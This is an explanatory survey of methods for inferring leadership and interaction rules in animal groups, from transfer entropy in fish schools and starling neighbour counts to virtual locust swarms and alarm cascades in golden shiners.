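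Crosato and colleagues used local transfer entropy to follow U-turns moment by moment in schools of five fish. Each school swam for an hour at a time in a corridor 10 centimetres wide, where a fish can do little except swim on or turn back, and a camera filmed at 50 frames per second. They used the angle between one fish's heading and another's to predict the change in the first fish's heading. They tried delays from 0.02 to 1 second, and the average transfer entropy was highest at 0.12 seconds, which may reflect the fishes' reaction time.

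Transfer entropy was low while the school swam steadily and peaked near the middle of a U-turn. Its sign depended on the order in which the fish turned. Transfer entropy to the second fish that turned was positive from the one fish that had already turned and negative from the other three.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fish has a 10% chance of starting to turn now, judging by its own past. If a neighbour has already turned and is facing the other way, the chance rises to 40%. If the neighbour is still swimming alongside, the chance falls to 5%. When the fish does turn, the neighbour that had already turned provides log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits, because the turn was four times as likely given that neighbour's behaviour. The neighbour that had not turned provides log₂(0.05/0.1) = −1 bit, because the turn was half as likely. The negative value means that the neighbour's behaviour would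 mislead an observer trying to predict the turn, not that it misled the other fish.

The pattern of signs does not by itself prove that the fish influenced each other. If a noise startled all five and they reacted at different speeds, early turns would still predict later ones. The experimenters reduced this risk by placing the tank behind curtains and on a base that damped vibrations. The study can describe how a turn passes through a school, but it can't identify any particular fish as a habitual leader, because the experimenters pooled the data from all pairs on the assumption that all the fish followed the same rules.

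### How the inference goes wrong

If two runners follow a winding course 10 metres apart, both at 5 metres per second, the second takes every bend 2 seconds after the first. Their directional correlation peaks at a delay of 2 seconds, which marks the first runner as leader, although the second would take the same bends alone. Transfer entropy also wrongly indicates influence here, as it does with two people's umbrellas in the rain. An apparent pull can even occur if the first runner draws ahead on a downhill stretch, then slows on the flat while the second is still descending and closing the gap.

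The course is a common cause that affects one runner before the other. For pigeons, the common cause could be a landmark that the birds at the front react to first, which would also explain why high-ranking birds fly at the front. But Nagy and colleagues found that in all four homing flights, pigeons reacted sooner to partners on their left, whom they see mainly with the left eye. This counts against the landmark explanation because a landmark would not obviously produce that difference, although the difference was under 0.02 seconds in two of the flights.

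Indirect links cause a similar error. Suppose A turns left or right at random, B copies A's last turn 90% of the time, and C copies B's last turn 90% of the time. C matches what A did two steps earlier 82% of the time (81% when both copy correctly, plus 1% when their errors cancel out). The transfer entropy from A to C over two steps is 0.32 bits, although C may never have seen A. Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior* that any method that examines only two animals at a time will find too many links for this reason, however much data it has.

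Short records produce false links by chance. Among ten birds there are 90 possible leader-follower directions, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate yields four or five false links on average, even if no bird responds to any other. To estimate how large a value can arise by chance, researchers usually scramble one animal's record many times and recalculate. Simple shuffling works poorly for movement because real tracks are smooth and shuffled ones are not. Richardson, Perony and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical coupling during collective animal motion*, therefore generated artificial tracks that kept each animal's own pattern of movement but were unrelated to its partner's.

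They studied pairs of foraging meerkats carrying GPS collars, and asked whether the same animal led throughout. For each pair they calculated

D = [T(A→B) − T(B→A)] / [T(A→B) + T(B→A)]

which is 1 if only A influences B, −1 if only B influences A, and 0 if the influences are equal. If A leads for the first half of a record and B for the second half, D over the whole record is about 0, as if neither led. Richardson and colleagues therefore calculated it in short overlapping windows. Both the strength of the influence and its direction changed within a single bout of foraging, and influence ran from back to front as well as from front to back. Shorter windows follow these changes better but contain less data. In the smallest windows, significant influence was no more common than chance would produce.

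Which animals lead also depends on the time scale. Garland and colleagues give the example of migrating caribou. Older animals may guide the migration as a whole, while pregnant or nursing females, who need more food, steer the herd towards better grazing along the way. An analysis that uses a time lag suited to one kind of leadership can miss the other.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, describe a problem that would remain even with unlimited data and no hidden causes. Suppose a leader and a follower each either move (1) or stay still (0) at each step. The leader moves at random, and the follower moves at the next step if exactly one of the two is moving now (an exclusive-or rule). The four combinations of their current states are equally likely.

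| Leader now | Follower now | Follower next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither the leader's state nor the follower's present state is enough on its own to predict whether the follower will move next, since moving and staying still remain equally likely. The two states together determine which it does, so the transfer entropy from leader to follower is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This bit comes from combining the two states, not from the leader. Someone who began with the leader's state and then added the follower's would credit the same bit to the follower.

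The leader does matter here, since changing its state would change what the follower does next. James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures how much one record improves the prediction of another, but they object to calling the result a flow of information from one animal to the other, because the information may exist only in the two records combined.

### What the repairs can and cannot do

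The obvious remedy for common causes and indirect links is to include third parties in the calculation. Causation entropy does this:

C(X→Y | Z) = H(Y's next state | Z) − H(Y's next state | Z, X's present state)

Z can contain any set of other records. If it contains only Y's own past, the result is transfer entropy. In the chain of three animals, the causation entropy from A to C is 0 once Z includes B's turn at the step in between, because A's turn then adds no information about C's.

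Lord and colleagues built a search procedure on this measure. For each animal Y, the procedure starts with an empty set Z and repeatedly adds the animal that most improves the prediction of Y, until no addition helps. It then removes from Z every animal that the others make redundant. They applied the procedure to laboratory swarms of midges and found more long-distance links than they had expected. A midge's nearest neighbours were often not the best predictors of its movement. They use "causal" to mean useful for prediction, which is weaker than showing that one midge's movement changed another's.

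Conditioning on many animals requires a lot of data. If each of ten pigeons can be turning left, turning right or flying straight, the flock has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states, but a 12-minute flight provides about 3,600 observations. For this reason, Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020) consider full conditioning infeasible in practice in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*. The stepwise search needs less data, but it can miss neighbours that influence an animal only in combination. When an animal moves only if exactly one of two neighbours has just moved, as in the earlier example, the search adds neither neighbour.

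Intrinsic mutual information addresses the exclusive-or problem. It starts from the information that the leader's present state gives about the follower's next state when the follower's present state is known. The calculation then blurs the follower's present state in every possible way, from not at all to completely, and keeps the lowest value:

I(L→F) = minimum over F̄ of I(L's present state ; F's next state | F̄)

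where F̄ is a blurred version of the follower's present state. Without blurring, the value is the transfer entropy. With complete blurring, it is the ordinary mutual information between the leader's present and the follower's next state. Intrinsic mutual information can therefore never exceed either. Sattari and colleagues call what remains of the transfer entropy synergistic, meaning that it comes only from knowing both animals' states. What remains of the ordinary mutual information is shared, meaning that the follower's own state already supplied it.

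The table gives all three measures, in bits, for the simple cases. In the last row, the course bends left or right at random at every step, and the second runner is one step behind. The causation entropies account for every recorded animal but not the course.

| Case | Transfer entropy | Causation entropy | Intrinsic mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower copies leader 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
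| Exclusive-or of leader's and follower's states | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two neighbours' states, from either one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A affects C only through B, from A to C | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Two runners on a winding course | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Causation entropy removes the indirect link and detects the joint influence of two neighbours, but it assigns the full bit to each of them, for a total of 2 bits when the outcome contains only 1. Intrinsic mutual information no longer assigns the leader a bit that exists only in combination, but it also gives 0 for two neighbours who together fully determine what an animal does. It leaves the indirect link in place because the calculation includes only two animals. Researchers need causation entropy to find out which animals matter, and intrinsic mutual information to find out how much a single animal contributed alone.

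None of the three helps with the runners, because the course is missing from the record. In the Kenyan troop, any untracked baboon could have set off first and drawn two collared ones after it, one slightly later than the other. To distinguish following from a shared response, someone has to change what one animal does and see whether the other responds.

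## Which neighbours an animal responds to

A flock of 2,000 starlings has almost 4 million possible leader-follower pairs, too many to test one by one. For large groups, researchers usually assume that all members follow the same interaction rule and try to infer it. Part of that rule is which neighbours an animal responds to. Under a metric rule, an animal responds to all others within a fixed distance, as in the Vicsek model. Under a topological rule, it responds to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Under a visual rule, it responds to those it can see. Strandburg-Peshkin, Twomey and colleagues examined this possibility in *Visual sensory networks and effective information transfer in animal groups* by reconstructing each animal's field of view.

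### Counting a starling's neighbours

In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues looked for traces of the rule in the birds' positions in ten of the flocks over Rome. If starlings ignored each other, a bird's nearest neighbour would be equally likely to lie in any direction. In these flocks, it was seldom directly ahead or behind. The direction of the tenth-nearest neighbour showed no such bias. The researchers took the point where the bias disappears as the limit of the interaction, and located it as follows.

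1. For each bird, draw an arrow of length 1 towards its nth-nearest neighbour. Leave out birds near the edge of the flock, whose neighbours lie mostly on one side.
2. Find the axis **W** along which these arrows point least.
3. Compute γ(n) = (**W** · **V**)², where **V** is an arrow of length 1 in the flock's direction of flight. The result is 1 if the emptiest axis is the direction of flight. It averages 1/3 if **W** is random, because the squares of an arrow's three components add up to 1.
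4. Repeat for the first neighbour, the second, the third and so on, and find the rank at which γ falls to 1/3.

In one flock the bias disappeared at the sixth nearest neighbour, which was 1.25 metres away on average. That flock alone can't show whether its birds respond to their six nearest neighbours or to every bird within 1.25 metres, because the two rules make different predictions only when density changes.

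Suppose a starling responds to eight neighbours, the farthest of them 1.5 metres away, and the flock then spreads out until its density falls to one eighth. Every distance doubles, because 2³ = 8. If the bird follows a metric rule with a range of 1.5 metres, it now responds to only one neighbour. If it follows a topological rule, it still responds to all eight, the farthest of them now 3 metres away.

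The ten flocks differed enough in spacing for this test. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 to 1.51 metres, so a radius that contained ten birds in the densest flock would contain only one in the sparsest. As a topological rule predicts, the range in metres grew with the spacing, while the range counted in birds had no detectable relation to spacing. Spacing accounted for 78% of the variation in the range in metres, and the range counted in birds averaged between six and seven.

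Ballerini and colleagues suggest that a topological rule helps a flock stay together when a falcon attacks. In their simulations, 200 birds flew past a predator that repelled them. Flocks with a metric rule most often broke into five pieces, while flocks with a topological rule most often stayed whole. Evolution might favour a topological rule for this reason, but the simulations are not evidence that starlings use one.

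The field evidence comes from only ten of about 500 recorded events, chosen partly because they had sharp edges and were not too dense for the software. Castellana, Bialek and colleagues note in *Entropic forces in a non-equilibrium system* (2016) that spacing within a single flock is fairly uniform, so the case for a topological rule depends on comparing different flocks. The results would be the same if each bird responded to every other bird within about 1.9 times the flock's average spacing. Ballerini and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but consider a fixed number of neighbours simpler and closer to what birds can perceive. In laboratory experiments, trained pigeons could tell sets of objects apart by number only if each set had fewer than seven.

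### Force maps of fish

The starling method infers a rule from the birds' positions. In a tank, a camera can also record how a fish responds just after a neighbour moves into a given position. A force map summarizes these responses, with "force" meaning only a change in velocity. To make the map, a researcher aligns every video frame so that one fish, the focal fish, is at the centre and faces up the page. The researcher then records where a neighbour is and how the focal fish changes speed and direction. Averaging these changes over many frames gives one value for each position the neighbour can occupy.

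Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, mapped these forces in groups of two and three golden shiners. The fish coordinated largely by adjusting their speed, and tended to copy the turns of fish ahead of them. The study found no evidence that the fish matched each other's orientation directly. In groups of three, a fish's movement differed substantially from the average of its responses to each neighbour separately, although most models of collective motion assume such averaging. The spatial pattern of the forces also appeared in groups of 10 and 30.

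For *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish*, Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues (2011) filmed groups of two, four and eight mosquitofish. A fish slowed down if a neighbour was less than about 6 centimetres (roughly two body lengths) ahead, and sped up if one was that close behind. At greater distances the responses reversed, so the fish closed the gap. Fish turned towards a neighbour's position but showed only weak signs of matching its orientation. Groups can still align, because a fish that follows another takes up its direction about a second later.

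A force map can't separate the effects of several neighbours present at once. Herbert-Read and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which a fish's movement is the sum of five influences: its own recent movement, the nearest wall, and its first, second and third neighbours. Of the three neighbours, the nearest had the strongest effect. When it was 15 centimetres ahead, it produced five times as much acceleration as the second-nearest did from the same position.

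Simple correlations would have given a different answer, because a fish's turns correlated as strongly with those of its second and third neighbours as with those of its first. Indirect links can produce such correlations. The starling result may have the same weakness, because birds several links away could end up in non-random positions even if each bird adjusted its position to only one or two others.

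Force maps can show interactions that don't exist. In *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*, Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014) simulated points that never responded to each other. The points followed a shared winding path at a fixed spacing, with random errors added to their positions. When one point travelled behind the other, the force maps resembled those of fish, and the points appeared to speed up to catch a distant neighbour and slow down to avoid a close one. When the points travelled side by side, they seemed to turn to avoid collisions, as pigeons do.

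The cause is regression to the mean. Suppose a tracking error places a fish 1 centimetre too far back in one frame. In the next frame the error is probably smaller, so the fish appears to have sped up to close the gap. Real wobbles around a preferred position have the same effect. Perna and colleagues conclude that many published force maps mainly describe how animals hold formation, which may have little to do with how they choose where to go. The simulations do not fully match the real data, in which the zone where animals avoid each other is roughly circular. In the simulations it forms a band, probably because the simulated points never swap places.

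The same simulations weaken both claims about the number of neighbours. With three points, the apparent response to two neighbours was stronger than the average of the separate responses, so the departure from averaging seen in golden shiners does not by itself prove that they combine information from two neighbours. In a group that holds a fixed formation, one neighbour's position is enough to predict most of a fish's movement, which could explain why mosquitofish seemed to respond mainly to a single neighbour.

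Mudaliar and Schaerf (2023), in *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups*, tested the method on simulated groups whose rules they knew. The simpler maps recovered the general form of an alignment rule but overestimated the distance over which it applied. Neighbours could also be well aligned in simulations that contained no alignment rule.

### Rules that differ between species and situations

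Chimney swifts, unlike starlings, seem to follow a metric rule. In *Three-dimensional trajectories and network analyses of group behaviour within chimney swift flocks*, Evangelista, Ray and colleagues (2017) tracked about 1,800 birds for half an hour as they circled a chimney and dropped in to roost. The researchers had expected a topological rule, but headings were most similar between birds about 1.4 metres apart, however tightly the flock was packed. Circling complicates the result, because birds at different points on a loop fly in different directions even if they ignore each other.

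Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, found both kinds of rule in one species. They filmed six flocks flying to their winter roosts, and ten that gathered to mob a model predator after hearing recorded alarm calls. To separate the effects of distance and rank in order of nearness, they compared neighbours of the same rank at different distances, and of different ranks at the same distance. In mobbing flocks, the bias in neighbours' positions around a bird depended mainly on distance and extended to about 5 metres. In flocks on their way to roost, it depended mainly on rank, and birds typically interacted with seven or eight neighbours.

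The two kinds of flock also responded differently to crowding. Mobbing jackdaws were disordered when sparse and became more aligned as density rose, as the Vicsek model predicts. Jackdaws on their way to roost were almost perfectly aligned at every density. Ling and colleagues checked that the mobbing birds were not simply circling the model predator, and found them most often directly above it. Alignment is harder to interpret in the birds going to roost, because their shared destination would help align them under any rule. The evidence for a topological rule in these flocks therefore comes mainly from the birds' positions.

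The rule also varies among fish. *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming* reports that the rummy-nose tetra both approaches its neighbours and aligns with them. Puy, Gimeno and colleagues (2024), in *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish*, found that schooling fish tend to align only with neighbours swimming faster than themselves. Who the neighbour is may also matter. De Lamo and colleagues review evidence that animals of many species respond more to companions with whom they have strong social ties, even when others are closer. A force map that pools all pairs averages out these preferences.

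### Several rules for one pattern

A simulation that looks like a real group is weak evidence for the interaction rule behind it, though it is often used as support. Perna and colleagues point out that almost all existing models produce realistic-looking groups under some settings. In *Flocking*, Kumar and De (2021) simulated 100 to 500 points that aligned either with all neighbours within a radius or with a fixed number of the nearest. Both versions became fully aligned once the radius or the number was large enough, so an aligned flock is not evidence for one rule over the other.

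Detailed statistics can leave the same ambiguity. *Computational and robotic modeling reveal parsimonious combinations of interactions between individuals* compares real fish with simulated ones on five measures of group movement. Each simulated fish responded to its nearest neighbours, to neighbours picked at random, or to the neighbours with the most influence on its heading. The table gives the average difference between simulated and real fish, so smaller numbers mean a closer match. When the simulated fish ignored each other, the difference was 0.390.

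| Neighbours each fish responds to | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Random | 0.141 | 0.059 | 0.038 |
| Most influential | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.032 |

A model in which each fish responds to three neighbours comes close to matching real fish even when those neighbours are chosen at random. In a small group, different rules for choosing neighbours are likely to pick many of the same fish, and this overlap grows with the number chosen. Someone who tested only the nearest-three rule would get an excellent fit and could wrongly conclude that fish choose which neighbours to respond to by nearness.

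Held-out prediction is a stricter test. Researchers fit each model to part of the data and score its predictions on the rest. A flexible model can fit chance features of the recordings it was fitted to, but this does not help it predict new ones. The test can also show whether an extra neighbour is worth including, since a useful one should improve predictions on the held-out recordings. *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish* describes a neural network suited to this kind of scoring, because it predicts whether a fish will turn right or left one second later. In that model, zebrafish align with fast neighbours and approach slow ones, whichever way the slow ones face. This partly agrees with the result of Puy and colleagues.

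Correctly predicting a quantity that was not used to fit a model is much stronger evidence for the model than producing a realistic picture. Castellana and colleagues describe a starling model fitted only to how closely each bird's direction agreed with the average direction of its neighbours. Without further adjustment, it accurately predicted how the directions of birds were related at distances up to nearly the size of the flock. However, Castellana and colleagues warn that infinitely many ways of moving could produce the same long-run frequencies of directions, so the model does not show how a bird adjusts its flight from moment to moment.

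Accurate predictions do not show that animals interact either. An interaction rule fitted to the simulated points of Perna and colleagues would pass a held-out test, because one point's position does help to predict the other's next movement. Held-out recordings made under the same conditions as the rest also cannot distinguish between rules that give the same result under those conditions. Distinguishing between them requires a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

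### Locusts in a virtual swarm

Young desert locusts, which can't yet fly, march together in bands. They had been a leading example for alignment models because an earlier laboratory study appeared to show that they became ordered as density rose. But density and order tend to rise together in real groups, so it is hard to tell which one an insect responds to.

In 2025, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues used virtual reality to separate the effects of density and order in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*. A real locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place, surrounded by projected images of marching locusts. The researchers varied the swarm's density from 1 to 64 insects per square metre and, independently, its order from random to perfect alignment. The real locusts followed well-ordered swarms even when these were sparse, and density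 made no significant difference. The effect of density in the earlier laboratory data also disappeared when the team reanalysed those data to allow for differences in group size.

Using virtual locusts also establishes the direction of influence, which can be unclear in recordings of real groups. Couzin, the study's senior author, calls inferring interactions "notoriously difficult" in the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms*, because each animal both influences the others and responds to them. The virtual locusts did not respond to the real one, so any influence ran from them to it.

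A locust that follows an ordered swarm could be aligning with its neighbours or chasing individual ones. To tell these apart, Sayin and colleagues placed locusts midway between two virtual bands that marched in the same direction. In a standard model with both attraction and alignment, the pulls from the two sides cancel, and the locust should march parallel to the bands. Most of the 50 locusts instead headed towards one band or the other, roughly at right angles to the march.

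The proposed explanation is a model of a ring of nerve cells, each of which represents a direction. Every visible neighbour raises activity at the point on the ring that matches its bearing. Nearby cells excite each other and distant ones suppress each other, so two neighbours in similar directions produce a single peak between them, while two in very different directions produce separate peaks, one of which suppresses the other. The locust then heads in the direction of the remaining peak. As the model predicts, real locusts walked between two virtual leaders that were close together and followed one of them when the leaders were far apart, much as the Kenyan baboons did. Simulated groups of such locusts also become highly ordered, although the model has no rule for alignment.

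Locusts reared alone did not march with a virtual swarm, even though they turned with moving dots slightly more than locusts reared in groups did. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that marching is a visual reflex, in which insects turn with any large moving pattern.

The two-band experiment was artificial in that each virtual locust lasted only a tenth of a second before another replaced it, so that the real one could not fix on a single target. Evidence against alignment in locusts also does not rule it out in other animals. Perna and colleagues cite force maps of homing pigeons that show strong, explicit alignment, which may help a flock stay together over several kilometres. But their simulations show that tracking errors can create a false appearance of alignment when they persist from one moment to the next, as GPS errors often do. A test for pigeons would need to place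 a bird where aligning with its neighbours and approaching them would take it in different directions.

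## What fish see and how alarm spreads

Metric and topological rules select neighbours by distance, but a fish can't react by sight to a neighbour hidden behind another fish. Golden shiners, small freshwater fish that school near the surface, rely mainly on sight. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Revealing the structure of sensory interaction networks in animal groups* reports that shiners stop schooling in dim light. Disabling the lateral line, the organ with which fish sense water movement, seems to affect them very little. Researchers can therefore find out which shiners can influence a given fish by working out which ones it can see.

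### Rebuilding a field of view

Researchers use overhead video to calculate what each fish can see. Tracking software finds the fish's position, posture and eyes, and replaces its body with a simple outline. In *Collective detection based on visual information in animal groups*, Davidson, Sosna and colleagues (2021) represented each shiner as a four-sided shape with corners at the head, the two eyes and the tail. A program draws straight lines outwards from each eye. Each line ends at the first outline it meets, so anything behind that outline is out of sight. Davidson and colleagues also excluded a blind angle of 25 degrees behind each fish.

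A neighbour's apparent size is the angle it fills in this view. A fish 5 centimetres long, seen side-on, fills 28 degrees from 10 centimetres away and 14 degrees from 20 centimetres. If the same fish is 1 centimetre wide and faces directly away, it fills only 6 degrees from 10 centimetres, less than it would side-on from 20 centimetres. The nearest neighbours are therefore not always the most conspicuous.

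For a whole school, the result is a network with an arrow from each fish to every fish that can see it. The network is directed because a fish may see a neighbour ahead that can't see it. It is weighted if each arrow has a number for how likely the second fish is to respond to the first.

Shiners in 5 centimetres of water swim in a nearly flat layer, but they can still see past neighbours that are slightly higher or lower. A two-dimensional calculation misses this, so Davidson and colleagues gave each neighbour a 25% chance of not blocking the view. This increased how much the fish could see in the calculation, but members of large schools still saw less outside the school than members of small ones. Some species also get information through senses other than vision. In *The Lateral Line Facilitates Rapid Responses in Accelerating Fish Schools* (2026), schools of fish with disabled lateral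 lines shared less information while speeding up. A fish may also not be paying attention to a neighbour it can see, so researchers have to test a visual network against behaviour.

### Who follows trained companions

Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues ran such a test on schools of 70 shiners. They trained some fish to swim towards a stimulus, mixed them with untrained fish, and recorded 25 occasions when the trained fish set off and others followed. They counted a fish as responding at the moment it accelerated towards the target.

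In all the social models, the chance that an untrained fish would respond depended on the fraction of its neighbours that had already responded. The models differed only in which fish counted as neighbours. Two were the metric and topological models. A third, visual model counted every fish that filled more than a minimum angle of the untrained fish's view. The fourth, a Voronoi model, divided the tank into cells, each containing the points closest to one fish, and counted fish with adjoining cells as neighbours.

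The researchers scored each model by the average probability it gave to the observed responses across many random settings, so that no single well-fitting setting could decide the result. The visual model scored highest and the Voronoi model second, ahead of the metric and topological models. The comparison also supported social influence over the idea that each fish reacted only to the target.

In the visual network, two neighbours of a fish were also less often neighbours of each other than in a metric or topological network with the same average number of neighbours. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues infer that each visible neighbour adds more new information, since animals that watch each other tend to pass on the same information. Links between a fish's neighbours are about as rare in the Voronoi network as in the visual one, which may explain why the Voronoi network scored well even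 though it takes no account of what a fish can see.

### Startles without a predator

Alarm spreads faster than a move towards food, and it is harder to study because a threat often reaches many animals at once. In *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* (2015), Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues thrust a piece of black plastic over schools of 10 to 158 Pacific blue-eyes. On average, 84% of the fish turned back, in a wave that started near the plastic. Part of such a wave could arise without copying, because fish close to a threat react sooner than distant ones even when they ignore each other.

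Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups allows prediction*, avoided this problem by waiting for false alarms. A shiner bursts into an escape for no apparent reason about once every 3.3 hours. The researchers filmed schools of about 150 in a shallow tank that kept out most sights and sounds. They identified startles by accelerations far outside the range of normal swimming, and analysed 138 events. Some startles died out at once, while others set off a cascade that travelled at about twice the top speed of any fish. Shiners responded the same way to false alarms as to startles the researchers provoked with a mechanical disturbance.

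To find out what makes a fish respond, Rosenthal and colleagues looked only at the second fish to startle in each cascade, because at that point only one other fish could have alarmed it. They compared these first responders with the fish that had not responded, using a long list of visual and spatial features in every possible combination. A fish was unlikely to respond if it could not see the initiator, however close it was. Among fish that could, two features predicted responses best: the logarithm of the distance to the initiator, and the initiator's rank in apparent size among all the fish in view. The chance that fish i responds to a startle by fish j is

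P(i|j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.302 + 1.421 · ln d + 0.126 · r))

where d is the distance and r the rank, with 1 for the neighbour that looks largest. Doubling the distance cuts the odds of a response by 63%, and each step down the ranking cuts them by a further 12%. The rank brings in the other neighbours, because an initiator ranks low when many calm fish look larger. How fast the initiator swam or turned did not affect how far the alarm spread.

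The researchers then calculated this probability for every pair of fish just before each startle and used it as the weight of the arrow between them. The best predictor of a cascade's size was the initiator's clustering coefficient, which measures how strongly a fish's neighbours are connected to each other. Startles by fish in tightly connected neighbourhoods spread further on average, though a single one can still die out. This is a real test of the network because its weights came only from first responders, not from the size of the cascades.

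### Simple and complex contagion

Disease usually shows the opposite pattern, spreading furthest from people with many contacts who do not know each other. The difference depends on how many exposures it takes to pass something on. In a simple contagion, contact with one affected individual can be enough, and each contact acts independently. In a complex contagion, an individual becomes much more likely to respond after seeing several others do so.

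Suppose a fish can see either four or eight neighbours, some of which have startled. Under a simple rule, each startled neighbour might have an independent 20% chance of startling the fish. Under a numerical threshold, the fish might respond once two neighbours have startled, and under a fractional threshold, once half of them have.

| Rule | 1 of 4 startled | 2 of 4 startled | 2 of 8 startled |
|---|---|---|---|
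| Simple contagion | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Numerical threshold of two | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fractional threshold of half | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Both threshold rules are complex contagions, but only under the fractional one do calm neighbours hold a fish back.

This explains why clustering matters. Suppose A startles, B follows, and C can see A. If C can also see B, it sees two alarmed fish, which may be enough to pass its threshold. Under simple contagion, the link between B and C adds little, because C could already have caught the alarm from A. A link from B to a more distant fish would carry the alarm further. *Fragmented social networks promote complex behavioural contagions over infectious disease spread* (2026) reports the same contrast in simulations, where division into close-knit subgroups slowed a simple contagion but helped a socially learned behaviour to spread.

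Rosenthal and colleagues simulated all three rules on the networks from their recordings. The fractional rule best matched the size of the cascades and which fish responded, and the other two could not reproduce the effect of clustering. This is good evidence against simple contagion in shiners, though they compared only three rules. *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* notes that researchers still do not fully understand how behaviour spreads in moving animal groups.

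The fractional rule also fits the finding that fish near the front and side edges of a school were the most likely to spread an alarm and to catch one. These fish see fewer neighbours, so a few startled fish make up a larger fraction of those they see. They also have the best view of whatever is approaching. Their influence probably depends more on their position than on which fish they are. Davidson and colleagues found that lasting differences between individuals explained only about 8% of the variation in how much of the outside world a shiner could see, because the fish kept changing places.

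Nautilus' *The Wisdom of Fish Schools* explains that a fish loses food and energy when it flees from nothing. A fish that weighs alarmed neighbours against calm ones will ignore many lone false alarms. *Schooling of light reflecting fish* points out that in most standard models each fish averages its neighbours' movements, so the reaction to a predator weakens as it spreads. A shiner that passes its threshold instead startles fully, and its neighbours see a new alarm as strong as the first. The sizes of the resulting cascades vary widely, a pattern that some physicists associate with criticality.

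### How a frightened school changes

Schools spread alarms more readily when danger seems near. Either each fish has become more sensitive to its neighbours, or the fish have rearranged themselves so that the network carries alarms better. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019) used Schreckstoff, a substance that injured fish skin releases and that frightens other fish, to test which explanation was right.

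An automatic sprayer released either Schreckstoff or plain water into a tank with 40 shiners while nobody was in the room. On first exposure to Schreckstoff, the average distance to the nearest neighbour fell by about 2 centimetres. Each fish saw four or five fewer neighbours because nearby fish blocked its view, but other fish filled about 16 percentage points more of that view. The fish startled more often, and the average cascade grew by about one fish. By the third exposure, the fish had grown used to the substance. They still startled more often after its release, but they no longer bunched up and their cascades no longer grew.

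Fear therefore made individual fish more likely to start an alarm. To test whether it also made them more likely to join one, Sosna and colleagues repeated the analysis of first responders. Distance and rank in apparent size were again the best predictors, and knowing whether a startle came before or after the Schreckstoff did not significantly improve the predictions.

The researchers then simulated whole cascades. Each simulated fish received small doses of alarm from startled neighbours, in proportion to the weights of the arrows between them. It added up the doses from the past two seconds, divided the total by its number of neighbours, and startled if the result exceeded its threshold, so a lower threshold made a fish more sensitive. The thresholds that best reproduced the real cascades were similar before and after exposure. In a further set of simulations, the average cascade grew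 when the researchers changed only the fish's positions, but not when they changed only the fish's responsiveness.

Princeton University's *Get moving! The mystery of animal group behavior* quotes a co-author's comparison with a cinema, where a yell from the next seat is more startling than one from across the room. The nearby yell is more startling because it is closer, not because the listener is jumpier. Sosna and colleagues suggest that a school's spacing can act as a collective memory of danger, because it affects how the school responds to the next alarm.

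The evidence for this separation comes mainly from the model, because Schreckstoff frightened the fish and drew them together at the same time. The third exposure also supports it, since startles increased without bunching or larger cascades, but the fish were probably less afraid by then. A small change in sensitivity could also have gone undetected. A more direct test would be to bring calm fish closer together and see whether their cascades grow as much.

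### Companions that vanish

Tracks show that one fish moved after another, but not what the second fish noticed. *Neuronal detection of social actions directs collective escape behaviour* (Yu, Meyerhof and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in *Danionella cerebrum*, a glassfish about 12 millimetres long that is transparent enough for researchers to record its brain activity through a microscope.

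They first showed groups of four to eight fish a dark sphere that grew on a screen like an approaching predator, and calculated how large it looked to each fish. Fish sped up as soon as the sphere filled 7 degrees of their view. Fish that saw it reach this size early swam equally fast whatever their companions had seen. Fish that saw it reach this size late sped up sooner if most of their group had seen it early. Fish that never saw it reach this size sped up only in groups where most had seen it early, although this result rests on just 10 fish in these early groups and 33 in late ones.

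Even these fish may have seen the sphere at a smaller size, so they may have been responding to it rather than to each other. Yu and colleagues therefore removed the predator. A single real fish swam beside a screen showing five virtual glassfish, and a varying number of them fled when the real fish came within 16 millimetres. The real fish retreated from the screen, and retreated further when more of the virtual fish fled.

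In another version, the virtual fish fled, vanished or kept swimming. They moved either in the bursts and glides typical of the species or smoothly at constant speed. The table gives the real fish's average distance from the screen afterwards, in millimetres.

| Virtual fish's movement | Swam on | Fled | Vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts and glides | 40 | 84 | 70 |
| Smooth | 66 | 66 | 62 |

Real fish retreated about as far from companions that vanished as from companions that fled, but only if the companions had moved like glassfish. This may be partly because real fish were less interested in companions that moved smoothly, since they ended up farther from them even when the companions neither vanished nor fled.

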